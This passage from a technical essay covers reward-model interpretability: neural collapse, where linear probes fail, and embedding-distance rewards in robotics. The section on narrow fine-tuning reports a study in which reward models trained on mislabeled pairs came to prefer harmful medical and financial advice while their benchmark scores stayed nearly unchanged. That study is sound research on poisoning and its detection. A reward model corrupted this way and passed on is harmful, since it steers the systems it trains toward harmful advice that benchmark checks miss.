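A real network computes its activations with weights that all inputs share, and training usually penalises those weights rather than the activations. Removing h⊥ may then increase the training loss, for instance if the same weights also compute something the score needs. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) lists two related criticisms of the free-feature model. Its training dynamics differ from those of a full network, and its optimum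 ignores that some activations are harder to produce from the data than others.

A proof answers part of this by showing that, as regularized transformers and residual networks get deeper, their best possible solutions approach those of a free-feature model. However, that model has a different constraint. The networks' normalisation layers rescale every activation to the same length, so there is no longer a size penalty to remove h⊥.

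Fixing the length of activations changes the conclusion for a single output. The score is highest when the activation points along w and lowest when it points the opposite way. For any score in between, part of the activation must be perpendicular to w. The direction of that part doesn't affect the loss, so it could store the angle around the goal. Bradley–Terry training with one comparison per response still favours two opposite points, since they give the largest score differences for a given size of w. For graded scores, the free-feature argument no longer implies a line.

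The argument also assumes that training shapes h only through the score. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes a model that keeps the original language-model head attached to the same activations and continues to train it on text, out of concern that a randomly initialised reward head can distort the backbone's features. In free-feature terms, the language-model head uses directions at right angles to w, so removing them would raise the loss.

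### Collapse in trained regression networks

Andriopoulos and colleagues looked for this effect in ordinary networks that predict one to three numbers, and named it neural regression collapse. They used six datasets. Three came from the physics simulator MuJoCo, where networks learned to imitate an expert's control of simulated robots (Swimmer, Reacher and Hopper). Two contained images from a driving simulator, with speed alone or speed and steering angle as the targets. The last contained photographs of faces labeled with age.

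On all six, the last activations before the output layer collapsed almost entirely into a subspace with as many dimensions as there were targets, and that layer's weight vectors spanned the same subspace. When the only target is age or speed, the subspace is a line. The collapse didn't occur with zero weight decay, but a slight increase was enough to produce it.

Reacher is the closest of these tasks to the running example. In it, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a random point on a plane. The network receives 11 numbers describing the state and predicts two torques. Dong and colleagues estimate that the states vary in about 3.65 independent ways. A layer collapsed to two dimensions can't hold all of that variation, so it must merge some states in which the arm and the target are arranged differently.

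In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found that the effect extends below the last layer. They trained eight-layer networks on the three MuJoCo tasks and convolutional networks on the driving and face images, and tested every layer for four conditions. Here t is the number of targets.

| Condition | What they measured | Value in a collapsed layer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise suppression | Share of the activations' variance outside their t strongest directions | Near 0 |
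| Signal–target alignment | Similarity between the patterns of activations and targets, ignoring rotation and scale | Near 1 |
| Feature–weight alignment | Average cosine of the angles between the activations' t strongest directions and those the layer's weights respond to most | Near 1 |
| Linear predictability | Error of a linear prediction of the targets from the layer | Close to the whole network's error |

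They used the first condition to locate the first collapsed layer in each network, and the other three conditions generally held from that layer to the output. Weight decay was again necessary for collapse. Networks trained for driving with little or no weight decay reached low training and test errors without collapsing. In a synthetic task, too much weight decay produced collapse and worse predictions.

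The number of outputs is only an upper limit on how many dimensions the collapsed layers keep. One of their datasets has four targets, all repeated measurements of the same running time, and these layers kept roughly one dimension. A reward model with several outputs, such as ArmoRM with its 19 objectives, might keep far fewer than 19 dimensions if the objectives are strongly correlated.

Rangamani and Unal define a collapsed layer as one that "exclusively contains information about the target". Their measurements don't quite establish that, because a direction with little variance can still carry information. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to compute an easy feature and a hard one, both of which it needed for its output. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one only about 5%. A quantity that explains only a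 few per cent of a layer's variance may therefore still be readable, and the network may even use it.

Developers may also have a reason to avoid strong collapse, since Dong and colleagues found that the most collapsed networks had the highest test errors on five simulated robot tasks. Rangamani and Unal are more optimistic about collapse. Their collapsed networks recovered the true number of dimensions behind redundant targets, which suggests the networks had learned something general. Differences in regularization strength may explain part of the disagreement. Dong and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and greater depth can cause collapse with little or no weight decay.

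All of these networks were trained on numerical targets with squared error, not on preferences. They also trained for far longer than a typical reward model. Rangamani and Unal's MuJoCo networks, for example, made 1,000 passes through their data. A language reward model starts from a backbone full of features for predicting text and may train on each comparison only once, so it could stop well short of the optimum that the theory describes.

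### Two language reward models after narrow fine-tuning

The most direct evidence from preference-trained models comes from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, each on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. In each pair, one answer gave sound advice, the other gave plausible but harmful advice, and the labels marked the harmful one as better. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the labels favoured the politer one.

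The test used 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice. The original models never preferred the harmful answer. The Llama model preferred it in 88% of pairs after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, and in over 95% after fine-tuning on harmful financial advice. Most of these pairs were about subjects absent from the fine-tuning data, such as careers and home repairs. The control preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs. The original model scored 83.8 on RewardBench 2, and the two harmful versions scored only 4.8 and 5.3 points lower, so a developer who checked only the overall benchmark score could easily miss the reversal.

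To see what had changed inside the model, Puri and Prakash measured the angle between its final-layer activations for the sound and harmful answers. They measured it first at the last token, which they call the scored token, and then with the activations averaged over all tokens of each answer.

| Model and position | Original | Harmful medical | Harmful financial | Polite control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
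| Llama, scored token | 27.6° | 3.5° | 4.0° | 4.0° |
| Llama, average over tokens | 28.8° | 22.3° | 22.5° | 23.9° |
| Qwen, scored token | 31.3° | 11.8° | 11.7° | 8.0° |
| Qwen, average over tokens | 17.9° | 11.2° | 13.1° | 13.2° |

The control compressed the angular gap between sound and harmful answers about as much as the harmful versions did, so compression alone didn't reverse the preferences. The reversal came from a small rotation. In the original Llama model, the average sound answer was at 77.9° to the reward direction w and the average harmful one at 92.8°, and a smaller angle means a higher score. The control reduced this 14.9° gap to 1.2° but kept the order, while the harmful versions ended with harmful answers 1.0° to 1.4° closer to w than sound ones. The reward direction turned by less than half a degree. Most of the compression also happened before the preferences reversed.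 After 10 of 63 training steps, the gap had shrunk by 70%, but the model still preferred sound advice in more than 90% of pairs.

The change was concentrated at the one token the loss depends on, which fits the free-feature argument. Puri and Prakash also trained language models on the same pairs by direct preference optimization, whose loss depends on the probabilities of all the tokens. The angles in those models grew, in Llama's case from 19.0° to between 51° and 56°, which fits the argument too. But the angle shrank to 8° or 9° in a Llama language model that was trained simply to reproduce the harmful answers and had no reward head, so a single output can't be the only cause of the compression.

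### What an angle reveals about lost dimensions

A smaller angle doesn't necessarily mean that a layer has lost dimensions. Suppose a layer holds (10, x, y) for each point on the square. The activations of two opposite corners are about 16° apart. If training changes the constant from 10 to 40, the angle drops to about 4°, but a linear probe still recovers x and y perfectly. A wide angle also doesn't mean that a layer encodes many dimensions. A layer that holds (1, t), with t between −1 and 1, spans 90° but encodes only one number.

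The Llama reward model has a large shared component of this kind. Its activations all have a length of about 146 and point in nearly the same direction for every answer. Because it is constant, this component carries no information about the input, but it makes the angles between all activations small.

The published lengths, angles and score differences allow a more direct test of whether the activations moved onto the line of w. In the original Llama model, about a third of the squared difference between the two answers in a pair lay along w, a large share for one direction out of 4,096. If fine-tuning had caused the collapse expected with free features, that share would have risen towards 100%, but it fell to about a sixth in all three fine-tuned versions. The medical fine-tuning moved the answers closer together in general, shrinking differences along w, the direction that determines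 the score, by a factor of about 11 and differences at right angles to it by a factor of about 7.

Part of this compression may come from a term that Puri and Prakash added to the training loss to keep scores centred on zero, with a coefficient of 0.01. In its common form, this term is the coefficient times the square of the pair's summed scores. Sound answers in the test set originally scored about 30. If the control's answers also started near 30, the term began at about 0.01 × 60² = 36, while the preference loss for two nearly equal answers is about 0.7. Shrinking the scores would then have been the quickest way to reduce the total loss, regardless of the labels. Running the control without this term would show how much of the compression comes from learning preferences.

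An average angle between paired answers discards most of the pattern of activations, so it reveals less about what a probe can recover than measures that compare the whole pattern. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) demonstrates a tight link between several such measures and linear decoding. To find out whether the fine-tuned models had lost an attribute, one would have to fit a probe for it before and after fine-tuning. Collapse in language reward models is incomplete, because probes can still read separate attributes from the end-token activation that *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) treats as the model's representation of preference.

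### Choosing a layer and a token

The information used to compute the score is most likely to be missing from the last layer at the scored token, even though that is the natural place to study the score. A researcher who fails to find the gripper's position there learns very little about whether the model computed it earlier.

When the reward direction w is applied at every layer of the Skywork model that Nadaf examined, the difference between a pair's scores reaches half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, around layer 29 of 32. The model may have computed distance or correctness much earlier, in a direction unrelated to w, so the search should cover the middle layers as well. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found across 32 text-embedding tasks that the intermediate layers of ordinary language models often supply better features than the last one.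 Reward training gives a further reason to look there, although the middle layers may also have changed, since the harmful and control versions of Puri and Prakash's Llama model already followed the same course from layer 13 onwards.

Standard training puts less direct pressure on earlier tokens because it ignores the scores there. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) found that a standard reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the better of two complete responses 90.3% of the time, but only 52.0% of the time, close to chance, when he read its score halfway through each response. When he added loss terms that train the score at every token to predict the final score, accuracy at the halfway point rose to 74.3%, and in a 14-billion-parameter model it rose from 60.1% to 88.7%, so the first half does contain useful evidence. A fitted probe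 might therefore find a quantity at an earlier token even where the reward direction gives noise. By the free-feature argument, the extra loss terms could also spread compression to those tokens, which would make the quantities behind the score harder to find even as the score itself became easier to follow through a response.

The right token to probe also depends on where in the text the quantity becomes determined. In these models, a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so probing earlier tokens cannot detect a mistake in the last line of a proof. A researcher could instead probe the tokens in that line that come before the scored token, at several layers. Even if a probe finds the mistake, the score may not use that information, which the researcher could test by patching.

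## Ways of storing position, distance and angle that one direction cannot capture

A linear probe in the middle layers can miss a quantity that the network has computed there and that later layers use. The probe is designed to find quantities that grow steadily along one direction. Many quantities in trained networks do, but networks also represent quantities along curves, split them across several directions, store them at different magnitudes along the same direction, or store so many in one layer that they overlap.

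The assumption behind the probe is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form it says that every feature a network represents has its own direction, and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m.

Here z_i is the value of feature i and a_i is its direction. For any one input, most of the values are zero.

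### Why networks often use straight lines

Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying a nonlinear function. If the previous layer stores a quantity along one direction, the unit can extract it with that sum alone. Some connections apply no nonlinear function, including the output layer and the matrices through which attention copies information between tokens.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) uses these linear connections to prove that if a linear map can decode a feature in every context, then the part of the activation that determines the feature lies in the same subspace in every context. The proof is short because two activations h with the same reading u · h can differ only at right angles to u. The theorem assumes that a linear map decodes the feature. A reward model's score meets that condition by construction, but the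 distance that the score depends on may not.

A linear probe can miss information that a model uses when the model reads its activations through a nonlinear network. In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model answered about 95% of the problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right. With some other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Every layer of a reward model before the last one feeds into nonlinear units, so those layers don't have to represent information linearly.

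Networks may still store position along straight lines when the task rewards it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to name the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Linear probes fitted to some of the cities recovered the map coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that carried the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Storing coordinates linearly is useful for this task because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's nearly solves it.

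Distances and angles are harder to capture with one direction. Calculating a distance from coordinates involves squaring and taking a square root, and an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn.

### An angle on a circle

Suppose a layer stores the angle θ of a robot's gripper as h = (cos θ, sin θ), and that θ is uniformly distributed from −π to π. An arctangent that accounts for the signs of the two entries recovers θ exactly.

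The best linear probe for θ does much worse. The cosine doesn't help, because θ cos θ averages to zero over the turn. The sine has a covariance of 1 with θ and a variance of 1/2, so its best weight is 2 and the probe predicts 2 sin θ. That prediction has a variance of 2, while θ itself has a variance of π²/3, so

R² = 2 / (π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The root-mean-square error is 65°, and the probe predicts the same angle, about 20°, whether the gripper is at 10° or 170°. A researcher who saw an R² of 0.61 would probably conclude that the layer held a noisy copy of the angle. To read the angle properly, the researcher should fit one linear probe to cos θ and another to sin θ, each of which reaches an R² of 1, and then compute the angle from the two outputs with a two-argument arctangent.

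A narrow dataset would hide the problem, as it did on the square. If the gripper only turns between −45° and 45°, sin θ is almost linear in θ, and the probe for θ reaches an R² of 0.999.

A circular code can also suit a reward model very well. If the reward depends on how closely the gripper aligns with a goal angle g, a natural measure is

cos(θ − g) = cos g · cos θ + sin g · sin θ.

If a network stores the gripper's angle θ as two entries, cos θ and sin θ, then the cosine of the difference between θ and a fixed goal angle is a weighted sum of those entries. A linear reward head could therefore compute it from a layer in which θ is not linearly readable. If the goal changes from clip to clip, the network has to multiply the gripper's entries by the goal's, which takes a nonlinear step.

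Researchers had already seen circular representations in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found them in general language models, and believed they were the first to show such circles affecting a language model's answers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, then grouped directions that pointed similar ways and plotted what each group encoded. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles.

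Two numbers can be separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places could count as separate features if they varied independently, but the sine and cosine of an angle can't, because the value of one restricts the value of the other.

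To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a probe that maps the activation to the day's point on a circle, moved that point to another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. GPT-2 also had circles but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so a network can contain a circle that it cannot use to add days or months.

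Circles may be uncommon. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and could clearly interpret only a few as circles, though they did not know whether their method had missed others. They still regard the circles as linear in a looser sense, because each lies in a plane that a linear map can find. In that sense, the linear representation hypothesis can still hold if a feature can have a small subspace instead of a single direction.

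### Curves that pass a linear probe

A linear probe can sometimes accurately read a quantity that a trained network stores along a curve, as it did with the helix in the first section. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line. A linear probe after the first layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. Yet the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

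The curve helps the model measure a distance, namely how many characters remain before the end of the line. Attention compares two activations through an inner product. Suppose the model stored the current count a and the line width b on straight lines, as (1, a) and (1, b). Any such comparison would give a combination of a, b, their product and a constant, which for a given line width can't peak when exactly r characters remain. On circles it can. If the codes are (cos ωa, sin ωa) and (cos ωb, sin ωb), where ω sets how far one character moves the point, then rotating the first by ωr makes the inner product

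cos(ω(b − a − r)),

which is largest when b − a = r. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something close to this on the more complicated curves, each with a different offset, and together the heads give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The model then holds that estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

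Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probing and patching before they traced this calculation. In hindsight, they had been fitting probes for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. The first researchers to probe the Othello network had also fitted probes for the wrong quantities.

The exact shape varies. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to the same quantity in the open model Llama-3.1-8B and captured 69% of the variance, and 73% after the model was fine-tuned on line-breaking. A readout built for a perfect helix would therefore be only approximately right.

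Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows that a straight-line edit can fail when a model's activations represent position along a curve. In a model that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley, moving an activation along this curve made the predicted car travel smoothly up and down the hill. Moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the image, or made the car jump to a third position whose activation happened to lie on the line.

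Even a clear curve in a model's activations may show only part of how the model encodes a quantity. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that units in video models respond to different directions of motion and together form a ring, with no similar ring for speed. Editing the activation only within the plane of the ring did not effectively change the direction, which suggests that the models also encode direction in other dimensions.

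### Two rulers for one distance

The closest evidence on the geometry of physical tasks comes from *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, an October 2026 study of robot policies. It mainly studies MolmoBot, in which a vision-language model processes camera images and an instruction, and an action network combines the result with the robot's joint readings to produce movements. The researchers could move the arm and the objects at will in simulated houses, so they knew the true value of every quantity they tested.

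Position came closest to having a clean linear representation. The researchers fitted linear probes to the vision-language model's activations and tested them in houses left out of the fit. The probes recovered the gripper's three coordinates with an R² of 0.92 and the target object's with an R² of 0.75. Each position took up three dimensions of the activations, and straight paths through the room stayed nearly straight in those dimensions. A probe restricted to one direction would recover only part of the position.

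Some of the target's score came from differences between houses, such as the height of the table. Within a single scene, the target's R² fell to 0.57, while the gripper's stayed at 0.92. The target's position was readable mainly at the instruction tokens and the final token, and only after layer 12 of 36.

Distance was less simple. The researchers suspected that one direction could not give a policy both the range it needs to approach an object and the precision it needs to grasp it. They fitted one linear probe to states in which the target was less than 15 cm away, and another to states in which it was 15 to 70 cm away. The typical error was about 1.3 cm for the near probe and 3.6 cm for the far one.

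They then tried to erase each code. They removed the far probe's direction from all activations, fitted a new far probe to what remained, and repeated this until they had removed 32 directions. The R² for far distances dropped from 0.84 to almost zero, but for near distances it stayed at 0.71. Erasing the near directions had the opposite effect.

In a second test, the researchers fitted both probes to all the states. They rounded distances under 15 cm up to 15 cm for the far probe, and distances over 15 cm down to 15 cm for the near probe. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04. Because noise alone can separate two probes that measure the same thing, the researchers also compared copies of one probe fitted on different houses, and these copies had a cosine of about 0.23. They then repeated the procedure on artificial activations that stored distance along a single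 direction, plus noise. There the near and far probes had a cosine of 0.95, which rules out the rounding as the cause of the split.

A toy version shows how an ordinary linear probe can score well overall but fail at the short distances where the robot has to grasp the object. Suppose one entry of the activation holds the distance with a maximum of 15 cm and a random error of 1 cm, and a second holds the distance with a minimum of 15 cm and a random error of 4 cm. If distances are spread evenly from 0 to 70 cm, the best linear probe adds the two entries with weights close to 1 and gets an R² of 0.96. But it also adds the second entry's error to every reading, so its R² among distances below 15 cm is only about 0.14. A probe that uses the first entry alone gets 0.95 in that range.

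In MolmoBot too, the pair of probes outperformed a single probe for the full range. The working readout is therefore two linear probes and a rule for choosing between them. The study did not vary the network's numerical precision, so its explanation of the split remains a hypothesis.

The wrist angle also gave an unexpected shape. A complete turn should trace a circle, but the wrist joint stops at 172.8° in each direction. In the action network, a sweep through the full range traced an open arc whose ends were far apart, though they represent wrist positions only 14° apart. A linear probe can read the angle more accurately from an open arc than from a circle. On an ideal half circle the R² would be 0.99, compared with 0.61 on a full circle. An arctangent readout would be wrong here if it treated the two ends as neighbours, because the readout has to follow the arc from end to end.

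The arc arises partly because the action network receives the joint's reading as a plain number. When the researchers forced the simulated joint through a full turn, the camera images and the vision-language model's activation returned to their starting states, but the action network's activation did not, because the joint reading had kept growing.

For every degree the researchers added to the stored angle by editing it along the arc, the wrist turned about a third of a degree the other way. They interpret the stored angle as the policy's estimate of the wrist's current angle, so the policy turns the wrist back to correct for the added degrees.

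Some quantities were simpler. A single direction identified contact between gripper and object with 91% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common answer. One linear readout, fitted to the three components of an arrow pointing from the gripper to the object, was enough for the target's bearing. Its median error was 11.7°, compared with 33.1° for always guessing the average bearing. The two distance codes also appeared in two other policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on recordings of real robots, using the distance to the eventual grasp point in place of the distance to the target.

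All three networks are policies, and a reward model may organise the same quantities differently. A reward model that starts from a similar vision-language backbone could well inherit the three-dimensional codes for position. The separate codes for near and far distances are less certain to carry over, because a policy has to control its fingers to within a centimetre, while a reward model may only have to tell which of two clips ends closer to the cup. A reward model that processes only video also doesn't receive the joint reading that kept the wrist's arc open, so its code for the wrist might close into a loop. A sensible search would allow for these shapes without assuming any of them.

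### Several symbols along one direction

Curves and double rulers still give each quantity a small subspace of its own. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that doesn't. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single internal state, to repeat up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks gave a symbol the same direction wherever it occurred, and marked its place in the sequence by its size. With a shrinking factor of 0.4, for example, the state after three symbols would be

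h = e_1 + 0.4 e_2 + 0.16 e_3,

where e_1 is the vector for the first symbol, and so on.

The decimal number 0.738 similarly determines all three of its digits, but for random three-digit decimals the best linear probe has an R² of 0.99 for the first digit and only 0.01 for the second. Reading the second digit requires identifying the first and subtracting it. The networks do the same when they repeat a sequence. The largest component determines the first output, which the network receives as its next input. The network then subtracts that symbol, and the next largest component dominates.

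Csordás and colleagues tested three probes on the final states of networks of different sizes. One, the layered probe, repeatedly identifies the strongest symbol and subtracts it at the appropriate magnitude.

| Size of the state | Linear probe | Ordinary nonlinear probe | Layered probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
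| 512 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear probe's results would suggest that the smallest networks keep no trace of the sequence in their state, but these networks then repeat it almost perfectly. The ordinary nonlinear probe does little better, because it has to decode all the symbols at once. The networks with 512 or more dimensions store each position in a separate linear subspace.

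The code also depended on how the network would read it. Csordás and colleagues trained other networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, so they could not remove one symbol at a time from the stored sequence. At size 64, a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.89 on these networks, compared with 0.01 on the original ones. Together with the modular division experiment, this suggests that a layer's encoding depends on how the network later uses it.

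A reward model is less likely to learn this particular code, because it outputs one score and does not have to reproduce a sequence. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, since transformers represent many features in relatively few dimensions, but did not test this.

### More features than dimensions

A linear probe can also fail even when a network stores each feature as a direction, if the network stores more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. Some of the directions must then overlap, so a reading along one direction also picks up other features.

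Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain the problem using two features stored in a single dimension. Suppose f_1 is 1 when a robot touches the cup and 0 otherwise, f_2 is 1 when it bumps the table and 0 otherwise, and the two events are independent and equally rare. If the layer stores only h = f_1 − f_2, the best linear probe for f_1 has an R² of exactly 1/2, because half of the variation in h comes from f_2. A nonlinear readout that sets negative values of h to zero gets f_1 right except when both events happen at once. If each event occurs in 1% of frames, this readout has an R² of about 0.99.

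For larger numbers of features, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the equation at the start of this section. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe b_i whose reading is within some tolerance ε of the true value, for every allowed input. The reading is

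b_i · h = z_i (b_i · a_i) + the sum over all other features j of z_j (b_i · a_j).

The second part is interference. It stays small only if the probe for one feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions themselves can be close to one another. If distance has the direction (1, 0) and clutter has (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) reads distance perfectly and is unaffected by clutter. But the probe points 37° away from the distance direction, so an edit along it would also change the clutter reading.

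Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features when at most k of them are active at once. If any readout is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing show that

d of order k log(m/k)

is enough. The readout searches all the combinations of features that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. It requires knowing the feature directions in advance. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that

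d of order k² log m

is enough, and that at least the order of k² log(m/k) / log k is necessary.

The number of dimensions needed grows with k² because interference from active features adds up. If k features are active, each can contribute at most about ε/k to another feature's reading to keep the total below ε. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlaps are typically about √(log m / d), so keeping them below ε/k takes about k² log m / ε² dimensions. The lower bound proves that no other arrangement can use far fewer.

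If we leave out constants and the tolerance, a layer with 10 million features, 50 of them active at a time, would need about 600 dimensions for the nonlinear search and roughly 8,000 to 40,000 for linear probes. A typical reward model has 4,096 dimensions, which falls between the two requirements. These figures show only the scale of the gap, since the omitted constants could change them a lot. Adding a threshold or another simple activation function to the probe does not close the gap, because the lower bound also covers probes that only have to detect whether a feature is on or off.

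These bounds cover the worst possible combination of features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about k log m dimensions are also enough for linear readout if the directions are random and the probe only has to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features. A linear probe may therefore do well on typical inputs but fail on rare combinations that a policy may learn to produce during training.

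Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study new combinations of concepts in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They point out that a linear boundary between two concepts may not stay linear once the network has compressed them into fewer dimensions. A separate search for each input can recover the concepts, but sparse autoencoders, which use a fixed one-step encoder, fail on unfamiliar combinations. They trace that failure mainly to the difficulty of learning the right directions.

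Overlap can also make a readout misleadingly accurate. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress lists of the words in passages of text. They found that it recovered "Beatles" partly from the presence of related words. Its R² for the word was above 0.5 in ordinary passages but close to zero when the word appeared alone. A probe for a robot's distance to a cup could likewise depend on other things that usually happen near cups.

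In a version of that autoencoder with 800 dimensions and 10,000 words, the 522 most frequent words were linearly readable, while another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear step. Frequency matters because features that share a direction interfere little with each other if they are rarely active together. The distance to the goal has a value in every frame of a robot's clip, so a network would gain little by storing it in a shared direction. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about the character count, which is active throughout a text. Superposition is a more serious obstacle to finding something rare, such as a particular kind of mistake in a proof.

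## Robot and navigation rewards built on learned representations

A reward computed from a model's activations may hardly depend on position, even when a linear probe can decode position from those activations almost perfectly. The clearest examples come from robotics and navigation, where developers often define a reward as the distance between two learned representations instead of training a reward head on comparisons.

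### Distance between embeddings

Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, taught simulated agents a task from videos of differently shaped agents doing it. They trained an encoder φ, a network that turns an image into a vector called an embedding, and defined the reward for a state s as

r(s) = −(1/κ) |φ(s) − g|².

The goal embedding g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstration videos. The constant κ, the average distance from the first frames to g, keeps the reward in a convenient range. Before *XIRL*, researchers had compared images in the same way, using features from a network trained to recognise objects in photographs.

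The formula does not refer to position, so whether the reward rises as the task advances depends on how φ was trained. Zakka and colleagues trained it by matching frames across videos. They took frame t of one video, found its approximate nearest neighbour among the embeddings of a second video, and then found that point's nearest neighbour in the first. The loss was the squared difference between t and the frame number where this cycle ended. Lowering the loss requires the encoder to give similar embeddings to frames at the same stage of the task, even if the two agents have different shapes and strategies. Agents trained with this reward learned to sweep three objects into a target zone, including agents whose shapes were not in the videos.

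Yu and colleagues distinguish spatial distances, which compare two states directly, from temporal distances, which estimate how many steps separate them. Training can also determine what a score means. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained two encoders whose inner product, at the optimum, equals the logarithm of a value function, apart from a term that depends only on the goal. Distances between embeddings trained for some other purpose have no such guarantee.

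### A small share of a large sum

Suppose a linear probe reads position from an embedding z, and let P be the projection onto the directions that the probe uses. If δ is the difference between z and the goal's embedding, then

|δ|² = |Pδ|² + |(I − P)δ|².

The first term is the part the probe can detect, and the second is everything else. The squared distance weights both equally.

For example, let the embedding be (x/10, y/10, b), where x and y are a gripper's offsets from the goal in centimetres and b is the brightness of the scene, and let the goal's embedding be (0, 0, 0). In state A the gripper is 2 cm from the goal and b is 2, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 4 = 4.04. In state B the gripper is 10 cm from the goal and b is 1, so the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The reward is higher for B, even though the gripper is five times further from the goal and a linear probe can recover x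 and y exactly.

A small share for position leads to a wrong ranking only when the remainder varies enough among the states that the reward has to rank. If b were 2 in both states, the squared distances would be 4.04 and 5, and the ranking would be right. In a large embedding, the remainder can vary a lot. If 192 entries vary independently and by the same amount, and two of them hold the position, then position accounts for about 1% of the average squared distance, and its contribution has a correlation of only about 0.10 with the total.

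A probe can't detect this problem, because fitting the probe compensates for the scale of each direction. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove a related result about world models, which are networks that predict how an action will change an embedding. If two goals lie in different directions from the current state, stretching the embedding along one direction can make either goal the nearer one, and a world model that predicted perfectly will still do so if its predictor is adjusted to match. For example, if the goals lie at (1, 0) and (0, 2) from the current state, the first is nearer, but stretching the first entry tenfold moves that goal to (10, 0) and makes the second nearer. A linear probe refitted to the stretched embedding would have the same R², because its weight on that entry would shrink by a factor of ten.

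*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows that if the encoder's embedding is a rotated copy of the true state, planning by distance works as well in the embedding as in the true state, because rotation preserves distances.

### A world model whose distances stop growing

LeWorldModel is a world model that learns from images. To reach a goal image, its planner samples 300 action sequences and predicts the final embedding for each. It keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted embeddings have the smallest squared distance to the goal's embedding, samples new sequences around them, and repeats. Minimising this distance in effect maximises a reward like the one in *XIRL*.

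*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, which simulates two rooms separated by a wall with a door. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Poor prediction did not explain the drop. The planner plans only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps, the error of the predicted embedding was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

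Singh then compared true and embedding distances for 7,140 pairs of positions.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

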